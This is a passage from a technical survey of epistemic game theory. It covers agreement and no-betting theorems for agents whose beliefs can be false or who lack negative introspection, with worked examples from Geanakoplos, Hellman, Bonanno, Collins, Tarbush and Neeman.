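The weights explain how this is compatible with the agreement theorem. Multiplying each of her expected gains by the probability of the possibility set gives 1/7 for {a, b}, 3/7 for {b} and 1/7 for {b, c}. All three are positive, but b is in every one of these sets. To count it only once, we must subtract the middle term:

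1/7 − 3/7 + 1/7 = −1/7.

If her posterior for some event were q at all three states, we could add the equations for {a, b} and {b, c} and subtract the one for {b} to get q for the whole of Ω. But her acceptances give only inequalities, and subtracting one positive number from the sum of two others can leave a negative number, as it does here. If no weight is negative, we never have to subtract, so an agent who accepts throughout a self-evident event cannot lose on average there.

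The example also works when the states are equally likely. Dekel and Gul use the same possibility sets and a bet that pays the agent −5 at a, 7 at b and −5 at c. She expects to gain 1 at a and c and 7 at b, and her uninformed opponent always expects to gain 1.

An agent can also make this mistake about another person's choice. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. Brandenburger, Dekel and Geanakoplos (1992), in *Correlated Equilibrium with Generalized Information Structures*, give an equilibrium with six states. Player 1 chooses heads at three of them, where her possibility sets have the same pattern as in the bet on the two reports, and tails at the other three, where the pattern repeats. At every state, she expects to gain either 1/7 or 1, and player 2 expects to gain 1/5. But their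 choices match with probability only 2/5, so she loses 1/5 on average. With partitions and a common prior, both players would expect zero.

### Bets that are not common knowledge

A positively balanced agent can still lose a bet if she accepts it in some states but not others. In the second correspondence in the table, P(a) = P(c) = {a, b, c} and P(b) = {b, c}. Suppose the states are equally likely and the bet pays her −2 at a and b and 3 at c. At a and c she expects to lose 1/3, so she declines. At b she considers b and c equally likely and expects to gain 1/2, so she accepts. She therefore accepts only at b, where she loses 2. An opponent with no information about the state who understands her plan will always offer the bet, because he knows she accepts only when he wins.

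The bet goes ahead at b, but this is not common knowledge there. The opponent doesn't know whether she will accept. She doesn't know either, in the sense defined by her possibility set, because that set includes c, where she would decline.

An agent who satisfies S4 and nestedness cannot make even this mistake. Let M be one of her possibility sets. At the states where her possibility set is exactly M, she chooses the action that is best for M as a whole. The remaining states of M fall into smaller possibility sets, the largest of which are disjoint. Working up from the smallest sets, we can assume that her choices within each of these largest sets do at least as well, on average, as any single action, including the one she chose for M. Over the whole of M, her choices therefore do at least as well as that action, and so at least as well as any single action, including always declining.

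In equilibrium, then, no such agent can lose on average, and since the gains add up to zero, nobody gains on average either. Geanakoplos adds a small reward for declining, so the agents strictly prefer not to bet.

The light example, the first row of the table, satisfies all the conditions. Suppose both states are equally likely and the agent wins 1 if the light is on and loses 2 if it is off. She would accept only when she saw the light, so an uninformed opponent would decline because he would lose whenever the bet went ahead. If she stood to lose only 1/2 when the light was off, she would accept at both states, but he would again decline because she would gain 1/4 on average. An agent can therefore ignore bad news without other bettors being able to exploit her.

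Geanakoplos shows that the same conditions prevent purely speculative trade in markets where traders learn from prices. The conditions also imply a stronger agreement theorem, which Richard McKelvey and Talbot Page proved for partitions. If the agents estimate the same quantity and only the sum of their estimates is common knowledge, the estimates must still be equal.

### Would she not refine her information?

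An agent who knew her own correspondence would not make the losing bets. In the example with two reports, her possibility set differs at each state, so she could infer the state from it. She would accept only at b, and her opponent would then stop betting.

Brandenburger and colleagues discuss two ways to understand players who do not refine their information like this. The first is that everybody's errors are common knowledge but nobody can do anything about them. They find this unconvincing and prefer the second, that a player is unaware of her own correspondence. They observe that people who read a newspaper seldom ask how the article would have read if the facts had been different, even though they might learn something by asking. The players are still right about what the others would do at each state, which Brandenburger and colleagues consider no stranger than the usual model of a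 single person who misreads a signal but knows what each action would yield at each state.

The possibility that the agent learns from her own behaviour is a more serious problem for the bet that is not common knowledge than for the bet on the two reports. She accepts the bet on the two reports at every state, so she learns nothing by noticing that she has accepted. She accepts the other bet only at b, and if she noticed that she had accepted, she would realise that she was about to lose.

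Experience could undermine both, because someone who keeps accepting bets she expects to win, and loses on average, has reason to suspect her own judgement. Dekel and Gul report the economist Drew Fudenberg's concern that it will be hard to find a process by which players learn enough to reach a Nash equilibrium but not enough to discover their own information structure. Geanakoplos admits that his players could not reach equilibrium by introspection, though they might still keep to an agreement that none of them has a reason to break.

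Dekel and Gul also object to giving such an agent a prior. A prior represents how she sees the whole situation before she receives any information, but no coherent view of this kind corresponds to possibility sets that do not form a partition. Dekel and Gul therefore see little justification for combining these sets with Bayesian updating and equilibrium. Their objection is another reason to treat the bets as illustrations of particular mistakes rather than predictions about everyone who lacks negative introspection.

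The objection has much less force against the agreement theorem for S4 agents. Samet's disjoint pieces are exactly the cells that an S4 agent would obtain by refining her information. She may be wrong to ignore what her signals imply, but if her posterior for A is common knowledge, it is the same given each piece, so refining her information would not change it.

### Different priors under another name

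The earlier redescription of the ozone case, which used a partition and the wrong probabilities, works for all these agents. Each new state is a pair of a signal and an old state, and the signals are the agent's old possibility sets. She always knows which signal she has received, so her information is now a partition. For the bet on the two reports, the table gives her prior and the correct prior as relative weights.

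| Signal | Her weights on a, b and c | Correct weights on a, b and c |
|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | 2, 3, 0 | 2, 0, 0 |
| {b} | 0, 3, 0 | 0, 3, 0 |
| {b, c} | 0, 3, 2 | 0, 0, 2 |

After the signal {a, b}, she gives b a probability of 3/5, as before, so she makes the same choices. But before any signal, she gives b a probability of 9/13, when the correct probability is 3/7. She reasons correctly from this wrong prior. Her opponent has the correct prior, and this difference in priors explains why they want to bet.

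Brandenburger and colleagues prove this equivalence for games. For every equilibrium among players with non-partitional information, there is one in which players with partitions, but possibly different priors, make the same choices and expect the same payoffs. They also show that different priors can reproduce the effects of errors in calculating conditional probabilities.

Even if lacking a partition is like having a different prior, such agents do not all disagree and bet. We can see why from the balancing weights. The agent sees her signal before she chooses, so we can multiply a whole row of her weights by any positive number without changing her behaviour. To get the correct total for each old state (2 for a, 3 for b and 2 for c), we must keep the present weights in the first and last rows, since only they contain a and c. Those rows already give b a total of 6, so we would have to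 multiply the middle row by −1, and no probability can be negative.

The multipliers we need are Geanakoplos's weights for Ω. When no weight is negative, we can describe the agent as having the correct prior over the original states and being wrong only about how signals depend on them. If a weight is zero, she gives that signal no prior probability. If such an agent accepts a bet after every signal, she cannot lose on average, because her expected gains, averaged with this prior, equal the bet's true average. When a weight is negative, we cannot describe the agent this way, but the equations for posteriors still add up correctly, so S4 agents must agree even when they can be drawn into losing bets.

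Brandenburger and colleagues also prove the converse that any equilibrium between players with partitions and different priors can be reproduced by players with a common prior and faulty information. Their construction makes a copy of Ω for each player, and each player considers only states in her own copy possible. The players have positive introspection, but each is deluded at every state in another player's copy.

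Some differences in priors require false beliefs. In Matching Pennies, players with different priors can each be certain of winning. If neither believed anything false, the actual state would lie in both players' possibility sets, so both would have to win there, which is impossible because only one player can win.

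## Agreement and betting when beliefs can be false

Unlike the S4 agents who lost bets, KD45 agents have full introspection but can hold false beliefs. At a deluded state, they assign probability zero to the true state. Correct conditioning on true information never reduces a positive probability for the true state to zero, so it is unclear what a common prior would be for these agents.

### Two kinds of prior

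For example, an agent might assign states 1, 2 and 3 the probabilities 0, 1/2 and 1/2, whichever state is actual. Her possibility set is then always {2, 3}, and all three states form one cell because her beliefs are the same at each. Hellman distinguishes two kinds of prior that could produce such beliefs.

- A standard prior yields the agent's beliefs at ω when we condition it on the whole cell containing ω.
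- A delusional prior yields her beliefs at ω when we condition it on P(ω), the states she considers possible.

In this example the cell is Ω, so conditioning on it changes nothing, and the only standard prior is (0, 1/2, 1/2). Any prior that gives states 2 and 3 the same positive probability is a delusional prior, including the uniform one. An agent with the standard prior was certain from the start that state 1 would not occur, while an agent with the uniform prior considered it possible at first and then excluded it by mistake when she processed her signal, as Bob does with his broken box.

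A common prior, whether standard or delusional, is one distribution that is a prior of that kind for every agent. In the two-state story of the misspelt name, the friend rules out state a even when it is the true state, so the friend's standard prior must give a probability zero. The philosopher is sure of a when it is the true state, so his standard prior must give a positive probability to it. They therefore have no common standard prior, but any distribution that gives both states positive probability is a common delusional prior.

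Hellman notes that the same conflict arises whenever one agent is deluded at a state where another is not. A common standard prior therefore allows false beliefs only at states where everyone is deluded. No chain of steps leads to such a state, because the agent who takes the last step to a state is never deluded there. So agents with a common standard prior have common belief in no error at every state, even where they are all deluded.

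### One prior, two probabilities

A common delusional prior does not guarantee agreement. Hellman's counterexample has three equally likely states. Agent 1 always considers all three possible, and agent 2 always considers only states 2 and 3 possible. Let H be the event {1, 2}.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Probability of H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common delusional prior | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
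| Agent 1's beliefs | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Agent 2's beliefs | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The agents have these beliefs at every state, so it is common belief everywhere that they give H the probabilities 2/3 and 1/2. Aumann's proof averages each agent's posterior over all the states that the agent considers possible at some state. With partitions, both averages cover the same cell of the meet. The proof fails here because agent 1's average covers Ω and agent 2's covers only {2, 3}.

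The two agents can also bet. Suppose agent 2 pays 5 to agent 1 at state 1, and agent 1 pays 1 to agent 2 at states 2 and 3. Agent 1 expects to gain (5 − 1 − 1)/3 = 1, and agent 2 is certain of gaining 1. Multiplying the stakes by a million raises each agent's expected gain to a million.

Risk-neutral agents could multiply the stakes of any bet that both found favourable, even if they disagreed only slightly about the odds. Risk aversion usually limits this, because a large loss hurts more than an equal gain helps. But agent 2 thinks a promise to pay at state 1 costs nothing, so agent 2 can offer agent 1 as much compensation for the risk as agent 1 wants.

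Bonanno and Nehring proved that moderately risk-averse agents can make such unlimited gains exactly when qualitative agreement fails, that is, when they commonly believe that they lack common belief in no error. In the three-state version of the spelling story, the philosopher always rules out state b and his friend never does. The friend could promise the philosopher a high payoff if b does not occur, and the philosopher could promise the friend an extremely high payoff if it does. Both would accept, and their expected gains would be unlimited if their utility is unbounded.

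### Ruling out commonly believed bets

Hellman adds a condition about trust to recover a no-betting theorem. Strong common belief in truth holds at ω if, for every agent, P*(ω) is a union of that agent's possibility sets. A KD45 agent is never deluded at a state in one of her own possibility sets, so the strong condition is equivalent to common belief in no error. Weak common belief in truth holds at ω if strong common belief in truth holds at some state in P*(ω). The weak condition is therefore equivalent to qualitative agreement.

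In the counterexample, the reachable set is Ω at every state. Agent 2 never considers state 1 possible, so Ω is not a union of agent 2's possibility sets. The strong condition therefore fails at every state, and so the weak one fails too.

If weak common belief in truth holds at ω and the agents have a common delusional prior, then there is no bet for which it is common belief at ω that every agent expects a positive gain.

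1. Choose a state b in P*(ω) at which there is common belief in no error, and let M be P*(b). Nobody is deluded at any state in M, so each agent's possibility sets partition M.
2. Conditioned on M, the delusional prior is an ordinary common prior for these partitions.
3. M lies inside P*(ω). So if it is common belief at ω that everyone expects to gain, everyone does expect to gain throughout M.
4. With partitions and a common prior, this is impossible.

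Hellman also states the converse, that without a common delusional prior the agents do have such a bet, but this requires a looser notion of prior. Suppose that at state x agent 1 is sure of a, while agent 2 considers b and c possible. At a, both are sure of a. At b and c, both consider b and c possible, but agent 1 gives b a probability of 2/3 and agent 2 gives it 1/2. No single prior fits all these beliefs, yet no bet can be commonly acceptable at x, because a is reachable from x and at a one agent's sure gain would be the other's sure loss. The converse becomes correct if a prior may be concentrated on a and leave the beliefs at b and c unexplained, which Hellman's proof in effect allows.

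The theorem allows agents to make bets that are not commonly believed to be acceptable. In the two-state spelling story, weak common belief in truth holds at a, because b is reachable and at b the two men commonly believe that nobody errs. At a, each is certain that he would win an even bet on the spelling, so both would accept one. But the friend believes that they agree, so he expects the philosopher to decline. The bet would go ahead if they placed their bets in sealed envelopes, but if the philosopher accepted openly, the friend would have to revise a belief about him.

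Shared mistakes can remove a disagreement. Hellman's example has seven states and two agents with different priors, given here as relative weights. Agent 1's cells are {1}, {2}, {3, 4, 5} and {6, 7}, and agent 2's are {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6, 7}. The last row shows Hellman's bet with the payments multiplied by 32.

| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's prior | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
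| Agent 2's prior | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Payment to agent 1 | 8 | 8 | −192 | 96 | −4 | 1 | 1 |

If the agents process their information correctly, both expect to gain at every state. In the cell {3, 4, 5}, for example, agent 1 expects (−192 + 3 × 96 − 4 × 4)/8 = 10. Suppose instead that both mistakenly rule out states 3 and 4, whatever the true state. Their beliefs then have a common delusional prior, and no commonly believed bet is possible. This is a special case because the agents rule out exactly the two states on which their priors differ; other shared mistakes would leave the disagreement intact.

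### A prior without a prior stage

Many models have no earlier stage at which the agents shared a view of all the states before receiving signals, although a delusional prior suggests one. In these models, the states other than the actual one may only record what the agents believe about the world and about each other. The economist Faruk Gul objected that we then do not know what we are accepting when we accept a common prior.

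Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption under Incomplete Information*, translate the common prior assumption into a condition on present beliefs. Their local common prior at ω must give P*(ω) positive probability, but it has to yield an agent's beliefs only in the cells that it gives positive probability. In the spelling story, a prior that gives b probability 1 is a local common prior at a, even though a is the actual state and the philosopher is sure of it. Hellman's converse requires this looser notion.

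For two agents, Bonanno and Nehring prove that a local common prior exists exactly when the agents do not agree to disagree about any aspect of their beliefs, a condition they call comprehensive agreement. These aspects include expected values as well as the probabilities of events, and an example from Gul shows why probabilities are not enough. Agent 1 knows whether it is raining but not how likely agent 2 thinks rain is. Agent 2 can tell whether the state is in {1, 3} or in {2, 4}.

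| State | Weather | Agent 1's probability within the cell | Agent 2's probability within the cell | Value of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rain | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | rain | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| 3 | dry | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| 4 | dry | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.02 |

Apart from trivial cases, the two agents' probabilities for an event are never both common belief, so they cannot agree to disagree in Aumann's sense. But they have no common prior, because agent 1's probabilities would require states 1 and 2 to be equally likely, and also 3 and 4, while agent 2's would require 2 and 4 to be equally likely but not 1 and 3. At every state, agent 1's expected value for the quantity Y is 0.11 and agent 2's is 0.12.

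A local common prior may give the actual state probability zero, so it is too weak for some purposes, such as Aumann's derivation of equilibrium play from a common prior. For these purposes, Bonanno and Nehring define a stronger version, which holds exactly when there is comprehensive agreement, nobody is in fact wrong, and there is common belief in no error. Much of what theorists derive from a common prior therefore depends on beliefs being true as well as on agreement.

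### Collins on fallible agents

Collins accepts the mathematics of Aumann's agreement theorem but denies that the theorem applies to fallible people. He calls the states in which an agent is deluded her "doxastic blindspots". He then proves a version of the theorem for common belief. If two agents have the same prior, each assigns prior probability zero to her own blindspots, and their posteriors for an event are common belief, then those posteriors are equal.

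You and I may have different blindspots, which are states where our beliefs would be wrong. If I must give my own blindspots probability zero and we have the same prior, I must give yours probability zero too. But I have no reason to think a state cannot occur just because you would be wrong there. In Collins's three-state example, agent 2 excludes w3 and agent 1 does not, so their priors differ. Agent 1 gives w1 probability 1/3, agent 2 gives it 1/2, and these probabilities are common belief.

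Hellman's delusional priors answer part of this objection, because they let an agent assign positive probability to states at which she will be deluded. Collins notes that this can seem like a modest recognition of one's own fallibility. But it violates Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, under which my future probabilities should guide my present ones. Even if we reject that principle, a shared delusional prior produces agreement only if there is also weak common belief in truth. The modeller has to add the assumption that the agents trust one another, which a common standard prior already contains.

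Collins suggests that the agreement theorem might survive without zero priors for blindspots if each agent's way of updating ignores that agent's own blindspots and satisfies the sure-thing principle. He thinks any reasonable way of updating would do both. But the agents must also update in the same way. In Hellman's counterexample, they start from the same uniform prior, but only agent 2's method drops state 1.

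Hellman describes the conditions for agreement as fairly broad, whereas Collins thinks that rational people can easily violate them. They can both be right, because weak common belief in truth requires only one reachable state at which everybody trusts everybody. It can therefore hold despite many private doubts, but it fails when the doubt is public, as in Collins's case. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* raises a separate concern, that the usual arguments for a common prior show at most that rational agents update on the same prior, not that they know which prior it is.

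### How one trader's error reaches another

Bob's broken box shows what can happen when a trader trusts someone who is wrong. All nine states are equally likely. Anne's partition is {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8}, {9}. Neither trader knows that Bob's box reports 4, 5 or 6 at states 1 to 3 as well. A company's earnings are about to rise in the event E = {4, 9}. Each trader buys shares if he or she assigns E a probability of at least 0.3 and sells otherwise. The actual state is 2, so earnings will not rise.

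| Day | Anne considers possible | Her probability of E | Anne | Bob considers possible | His probability of E | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1/4 | sells | 4, 5, 6 | 1/3 | buys |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | buys | 4, 5, 6 | 1/3 | buys |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | buys | 4 | 1 | buys |

On the first day Anne makes the right decision and sells her shares to Bob. She then reasons that if the state were 1, 2 or 3, Bob would have given E probability zero and sold, so she concludes that the state is 4. Bob learns nothing from her first sale, because she would also have sold at 5 or 6. On the second day he sees her buy. She would not have bought at 5 or 6, because she would still have known that E was false, so he too concludes that the state is 4.

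From then on, both want to buy as many shares as they can. Hellman supposes they are market leaders whom other traders copy, so a bubble develops. If the box had worked, Bob would have sold on the first day, and Anne would have learned correctly that E was false.

Bob misreads a signal, while Anne misunderstands Bob. With the broken box, Bob would buy at all nine states, so if Anne knew about the fault, she would learn nothing from his purchase and would go on selling. The nine-state belief model cannot represent her mistake, because in it she is right about what Bob believes at each state. To represent it, we would have to add states at which the box works. Hellman acknowledges that Anne was arguably wrong from the start to take Bob's behaviour at face value.

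John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that two people with partitions and a common prior reach agreement if they repeatedly announce their expectations of some quantity. After each announcement, the listener discards the states at which the speaker would have announced something else. Hellman's theorem on communication covers the case where both agents can misread signals and neither suspects that anyone does. If their possibility sets overlap at every state, they still reach agreement after finitely many announcements.

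This is because the conversation runs as it would if nobody had made a mistake and the actual state were one that both consider possible. At state 2, Anne's and Bob's sets share only state 4. If they announced their probabilities of 1/4 and 1/3 instead of trading, both would conclude after one exchange that the state was 4, and they would agree that E was certain. They would both be wrong about the state, which the theorem does not rule out. If their sets did not overlap, one of them could hear an announcement that she thought impossible, and the theorem does not cover what she would do next.

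### Agreeing on decisions

Agents can also disagree about what to do, and Hellman studies such disagreements without using probabilities. Each agent has a rule that determines her decision from her beliefs. Hellman calls two collections of possible belief states, one for each agent, permission consistent if an agent in any belief state in her collection is sure that the other's belief state is in the other collection. He proves that the agents cannot agree to disagree exactly when their rules satisfy this condition: for any two permission consistent collections, if each agent makes a single decision throughout her collection, the two decisions are the same.

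This comes close to restating the conclusion, since the beliefs agents hold throughout a reachable set form collections of this kind. Its main use is to show what a common prior leaves out. A common delusional prior guarantees equal posteriors only if the two collections also cover the same states, meaning that their possibility sets have the same union. Permission-consistent collections always cover the same states when agents have partitions, but they may not when beliefs can be false. In the three-state counterexample, agent 1's collection covers Ω while agent 2's covers {2, 3}.

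Tarbush (2013), in *Agreeing on decisions*, uses false belief to defend an agreement theorem rather than to limit it. He starts from Yoram Moses and Gal Nachum's objection to Bacharach's theorem about decisions. Bacharach's version of the sure-thing principle specifies what an agent would decide if she knew only that the state was in a union of her cells. But in a partitional model she always knows which cell she is in, so she never has only that information.

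Tarbush adds the missing states. For each agent and each union of her cells, he makes a copy of Ω. At the copy of a state in the union, she considers the whole union possible, while everybody else has the same beliefs as at the original state. No agent considers a copy possible, so all of them are deluded there. At such a copy, the agent is more ignorant than everyone thinks, and the sure-thing principle becomes a claim about what she would do there.

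Suppose that the agents' decision rules satisfy this principle, that agents with the same information make the same decision, and that their decisions are common belief. Tarbush proves that the agents then all make the same decision. The reachable set is a union of cells for every agent, so each agent would keep her decision if she knew only that the state was in that set. Since they would then all have the same information, their decisions must be the same.

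The added states violate negative introspection as well as truth. If an agent's cells are {a} and {b}, then at the copy of a she considers both a and b possible and does not believe {a}. But at a she would believe {a}, so at the copy she does not believe that she does not believe {a}. Tarbush leaves open whether another construction could preserve negative introspection. Since nobody is wrong at any of the original states, his theorem does not answer Collins, whose agents are wrong in the situation the model describes.

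### Trading on other people's mistakes

A trader can speculate without holding false beliefs if she thinks another trader may act irrationally. Neeman (1996), in *Common Beliefs and the Existence of Speculative Trade*, keeps partitions and a common prior, so his traders are never certain of anything false. In his view, models without partitions cannot represent a trader's belief that another trader may be irrational, because they make irrationality a feature of the model instead of an event about which traders have beliefs. He treats it as an event by defining a trader as rational at a state if her action is best for her, given her information and the other trader's actions.

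Neeman shows that if both traders are rational with probability 1 and the initial allocation is efficient, neither can strictly prefer trade to no trade, even if the trade is not common knowledge. He therefore allows a small probability of irrationality and replaces common knowledge with common p-belief, which Dov Monderer and Dov Samet introduced. An agent p-believes an event if she gives it a probability of at least p. An event is common p-belief if everyone p-believes it, everyone p-believes that everyone does, and so on.

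In a three-state example of his mechanism, the buyer always places an order to buy, and the seller always places an order to sell.

| State | Prior | Value of the asset minus its price | Buyer's cell | Seller's cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 98/100 | 0 | {c, x} | {c, y} |
| x | 1/100 | 99 | {c, x} | {x} |
| y | 1/100 | −99 | {y} | {c, y} |

At x the seller knows that the asset is worth more than its price but sells anyway, and at y the buyer knows that it is worth less but buys anyway. At c both are rational, and each expects to gain 1. The buyer expects this because it gives probability 1/99 to x, where it would gain 99, and the seller reasons the same way about y. Each trades because the other might be acting irrationally. Both give c a probability of 98/99, so it is common 98/99-belief that both are rational and both expect to gain. If they are risk-neutral, they will trade any volume.

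The traders hardly disagree about probabilities, differing by only 1/99 on the event {x}. Neeman reports proving that probabilities which are common p-belief cannot differ by more than 1 − p, half the limit that Monderer and Samet had found. The difference in this example is exactly 1 − p. Such a small difference is enough for them to trade because the payoff is large in the unlikely case where the other trader errs.

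Neeman's general theorem requires partitions that overlap in roughly this way. Each trader must have a group of cells, and in every cell of her group she must give the other trader's group a probability of at least p. No union of cells from one group may equal a union of cells from the other, because trade would then be common knowledge there. Under these conditions, speculative trade is possible however small the probability of irrationality. It also occurs among risk-averse traders if they are tolerant enough of risk.

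Neeman illustrates irrationality with a trader who arrives late at the office, so that a junior colleague buys an asset instead of selling it. He emphasises that nobody actually has to be late. It is enough that some traders suspect that others may suspect it. The mechanism suits a market where traders send orders to a market maker without knowing whether anyone will take the other side, but not a deal made with a handshake, because the handshake makes the trade common knowledge.

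For any given pair of partitions, Neeman's trade disappears as p approaches 1. Hellman's and Collins's agents disagree even though every belief in their common belief has probability 1, because one agent is certain of something the other doubts.

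## What players choose under common belief and common knowledge of rationality

In most games, a player's best choice depends on what the others choose, which depends on what they expect her to do. Game theorists often assume that the players are rational and that this is common knowledge. Common belief is a weaker assumption because it lets players be wrong about each other. Whether it leads to different choices than common knowledge does depends on how strictly we define rationality and on whether the players move at the same time or in turn.

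### A model of a game

A game specifies the players, the strategies available to each, and each player's payoff for every profile, which is a choice of one strategy per player. Bonanno uses payoffs only to rank outcomes. An epistemic model of the game adds a KD45 correspondence for each player and the strategy she chooses at each state. A player must choose the same strategy at every state in P_i(ω) as at ω. She is therefore always certain and correct about her own choice, but she can be wrong about the others' choices.

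Bonanno calls a choice rational at ω if no alternative would give the player a higher payoff at every state she considers possible at ω. We can call this weak rationality because it rules out few choices. In the game below, player 1 chooses a row and player 2 a column, and each pair lists player 1's payoff first. The last column lists player 2's best replies to each row.

| | e | f | g | h | Player 2's best replies |
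|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 3 | 4, 4 | 4, 1 | 3, 0 | f |
| B | 5, 4 | 6, 3 | 0, 2 | 5, 1 | e |
| C | 5, 0 | 3, 2 | 6, 1 | 4, 0 | f |
| D | 2, 0 | 2, 3 | 3, 3 | 6, 1 | f and g |

Bonanno's five-state model, in which both players are wrong at w3, is a model of this game once we add their choices.

| | w1 | w2 | w3 | w4 | w5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 considers possible | {w1} | {w2} | {w2} | {w5} | {w5} |
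| Player 2 considers possible | {w1} | {w1} | {w4} | {w4} | {w5} |
| Choices | B, e | A, e | A, g | D, g | D, h |
| Who is irrational | Player 1 | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Player 2 |

At w3, player 1 is sure that player 2 is choosing e, and A is the best reply to e. Player 2 is sure that player 1 is choosing D, and no reply to D is better than g. Both players are also rational at w2 and w4, so at w3 each believes that both are rational. But their rationality is not common belief at w3. At w4, player 1 chooses D because she is sure that player 2 is choosing h, and h is never rational because g always gives player 2 more. So at w3, player 2 believes that player 1 believes that player 2 is irrational.

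### Deleting strategies

One strategy strictly dominates another if it gives the player a higher payoff whatever the other players do. Iterated deletion of strictly dominated strategies removes all such dominated strategies, then repeats this in the smaller game until none remain. In the example, each round removes one strategy.

1. Remove h, because g gives player 2 more in every row.
2. Remove D, because C gives player 1 more against e, f and g.
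3. Remove g, because f gives player 2 more against A, B and C.
4. Remove C, because A gives player 1 more against e and f.

This leaves A and B for player 1, and e and f for player 2. The profile (A, g), which the players choose at w3, does not survive the third round.

Bonanno proves that common belief in weak rationality allows exactly the profiles that survive this procedure. If it is common belief at ω that everyone is rational, then everyone is rational throughout P*(ω), the set of states reachable from ω. At these states no player chooses a strictly dominated strategy, because the dominating strategy would do better at every state she considers possible. Any state that a player considers possible at a reachable state is also reachable, so she is sure that the others avoid the strategies deleted in the first round. She therefore avoids those deleted in the second, and so on through all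 the rounds. ω may not be reachable from itself, but each player makes the same choice at ω as at the states she considers possible there, which are reachable, so the profile at ω survives too.

For the converse, let the states be the surviving strategy profiles. At each state, each player considers possible every surviving profile that contains the strategy she plays there. No surviving strategy is strictly dominated when the others are limited to their surviving strategies, so everyone is rational at every state.

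The possibility sets in this last model form partitions, so everyone's rationality is common knowledge as well as common belief. Common knowledge of weak rationality therefore allows every profile that common belief allows. It cannot allow more, because every S5 model is also a KD45 model. False beliefs don't change the result because the procedure deletes one player's strategy at a time, and no player is wrong about her own strategy.

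Common belief in rationality is also never false, because each player is right about whether she herself is rational. At every state she considers possible, she has the same possibility set and makes the same choice as at the actual state, so she believes that she is rational exactly when she is.

### A stricter standard

Under weak rationality, a player may choose a strategy even if an alternative would do just as well at one of the states she considers possible and better at all the others. Under Bonanno's stronger notion, she may not choose a strategy if some alternative does at least as well at every state she considers possible and better at at least one. Anyone who maximises her expected payoff and gives positive probability to every state she considers possible meets this requirement, because such an alternative would have a higher expected payoff.

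The corresponding procedure, iterated deletion of inferior profiles, removes strategy profiles rather than individual strategies. A profile is inferior if some player has an alternative strategy that meets two conditions.

- It gives her more against what the others choose in this profile.
- It gives her at least as much in every other remaining profile that contains her present strategy.

Each round removes all the inferior profiles. Bonanno's example is a three-by-three game.

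| | d | e | f | Player 2's best replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1 | 0, 1 | 2, 1 | d, e and f |
| B | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | f |
| C | 1, 4 | 1, 3 | 0, 3 | d |

No strategy here strictly dominates another, so weak rationality allows all nine profiles. Deleting inferior profiles removes six of them.

| Round | Profile removed | Who has a better alternative | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (B, e) | Player 2 | f |
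| 1 | (C, e) | Player 2 | d |
| 1 | (C, f) | Player 1 | B |
| 2 | (B, d) and (B, f) | Player 1 | A |
| 2 | (C, d) | Player 1 | A |

In the first round, player 1's strategy A does not make (B, d) inferior, because A does worse than B against e. Once (B, e) is eliminated, only d and f remain alongside B, and A does better than B against both. Bonanno leaves (C, e) until the second round and so needs a third round, but reaches the same result, in which player 1 chooses A and player 2 may choose anything. Player 1 may get a payoff of 0, since A is a reasonable choice as long as she also considers d or f possible.

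Bonanno proves that common knowledge of strong rationality allows exactly the profiles that survive deletion. The main part of the proof shows that the players never choose a deleted profile. Suppose strong rationality is common knowledge at ω, and at some reachable state b the players choose a profile that is inferior because player i has a better alternative t.

1. Player i makes the same choice at every state in P_i(b), and these states are all reachable.
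2. The profiles at reachable states have all survived so far, so t does at least as well as her choice throughout P_i(b).
3. The state b is itself in P_i(b), and t does better there.
4. Her choice at b is therefore not strongly rational, which contradicts the assumption.

So the first round deletes no profile chosen at a reachable state, and the same argument applies to each later round. Since ω is reachable from itself, the profile chosen at ω survives every round.

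Step 3 requires reflexivity because whether a profile is inferior depends on what the others actually choose, while whether a choice is strongly rational depends on what the player considers possible. The truth axiom connects the two by placing the actual state among those she considers possible. The final step also uses reflexivity, to put ω in its own reachable set.

### Where belief and knowledge differ

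Bonanno shows with a two-by-two game that the result fails for KD45 players.

| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| b | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

The model has two states.

| State | Choices | Player 1 considers possible | Player 2 considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | b, d | {w2} | {w1} |
| w2 | b, c | {w2} | {w2} |

Player 1 is always sure that player 2 is choosing c. Against c, both of player 1's strategies give her 1, so b is strongly rational. Player 2 is always sure that player 1 is choosing b, and both c and d give player 2 a payoff of 1 against b. Both players are therefore strongly rational at both states, and this is common belief. But at w1 they choose (b, d), where player 1 gets 0 and could have had 1.

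Common knowledge of strong rationality excludes (b, d), which is inferior because a gives player 1 more than b against d and the same against c. It also excludes (a, d), which is inferior because player 2 would do better with c, so only (a, c) and (b, c) survive. At w1, player 1 can choose b only because she wrongly rules out d. If she considered w1 possible there, even alongside w2, b would no longer be strongly rational.

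The example depends on ties, where a player is indifferent between two of her own strategies given what the others choose. Without ties, any alternative that did at least as well would do strictly better, so the two procedures would leave the same profiles. Ties are common when players move in turn, so the difference can matter in such games. For example, a player who ends a game at the first move gets the same payoff whatever the others had planned to do later.

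### What common belief in no error adds

We can exclude the inferior profile with an assumption weaker than knowledge. Step 3 requires only common belief in no error, which means that nobody is mistaken at any reachable state. If the players commonly believe that everyone is strongly rational and that nobody is mistaken, they commonly believe that they are choosing a surviving profile. In the two-by-two game, common belief in no error fails at w1 because player 2 is sure that player 1 is mistaken.

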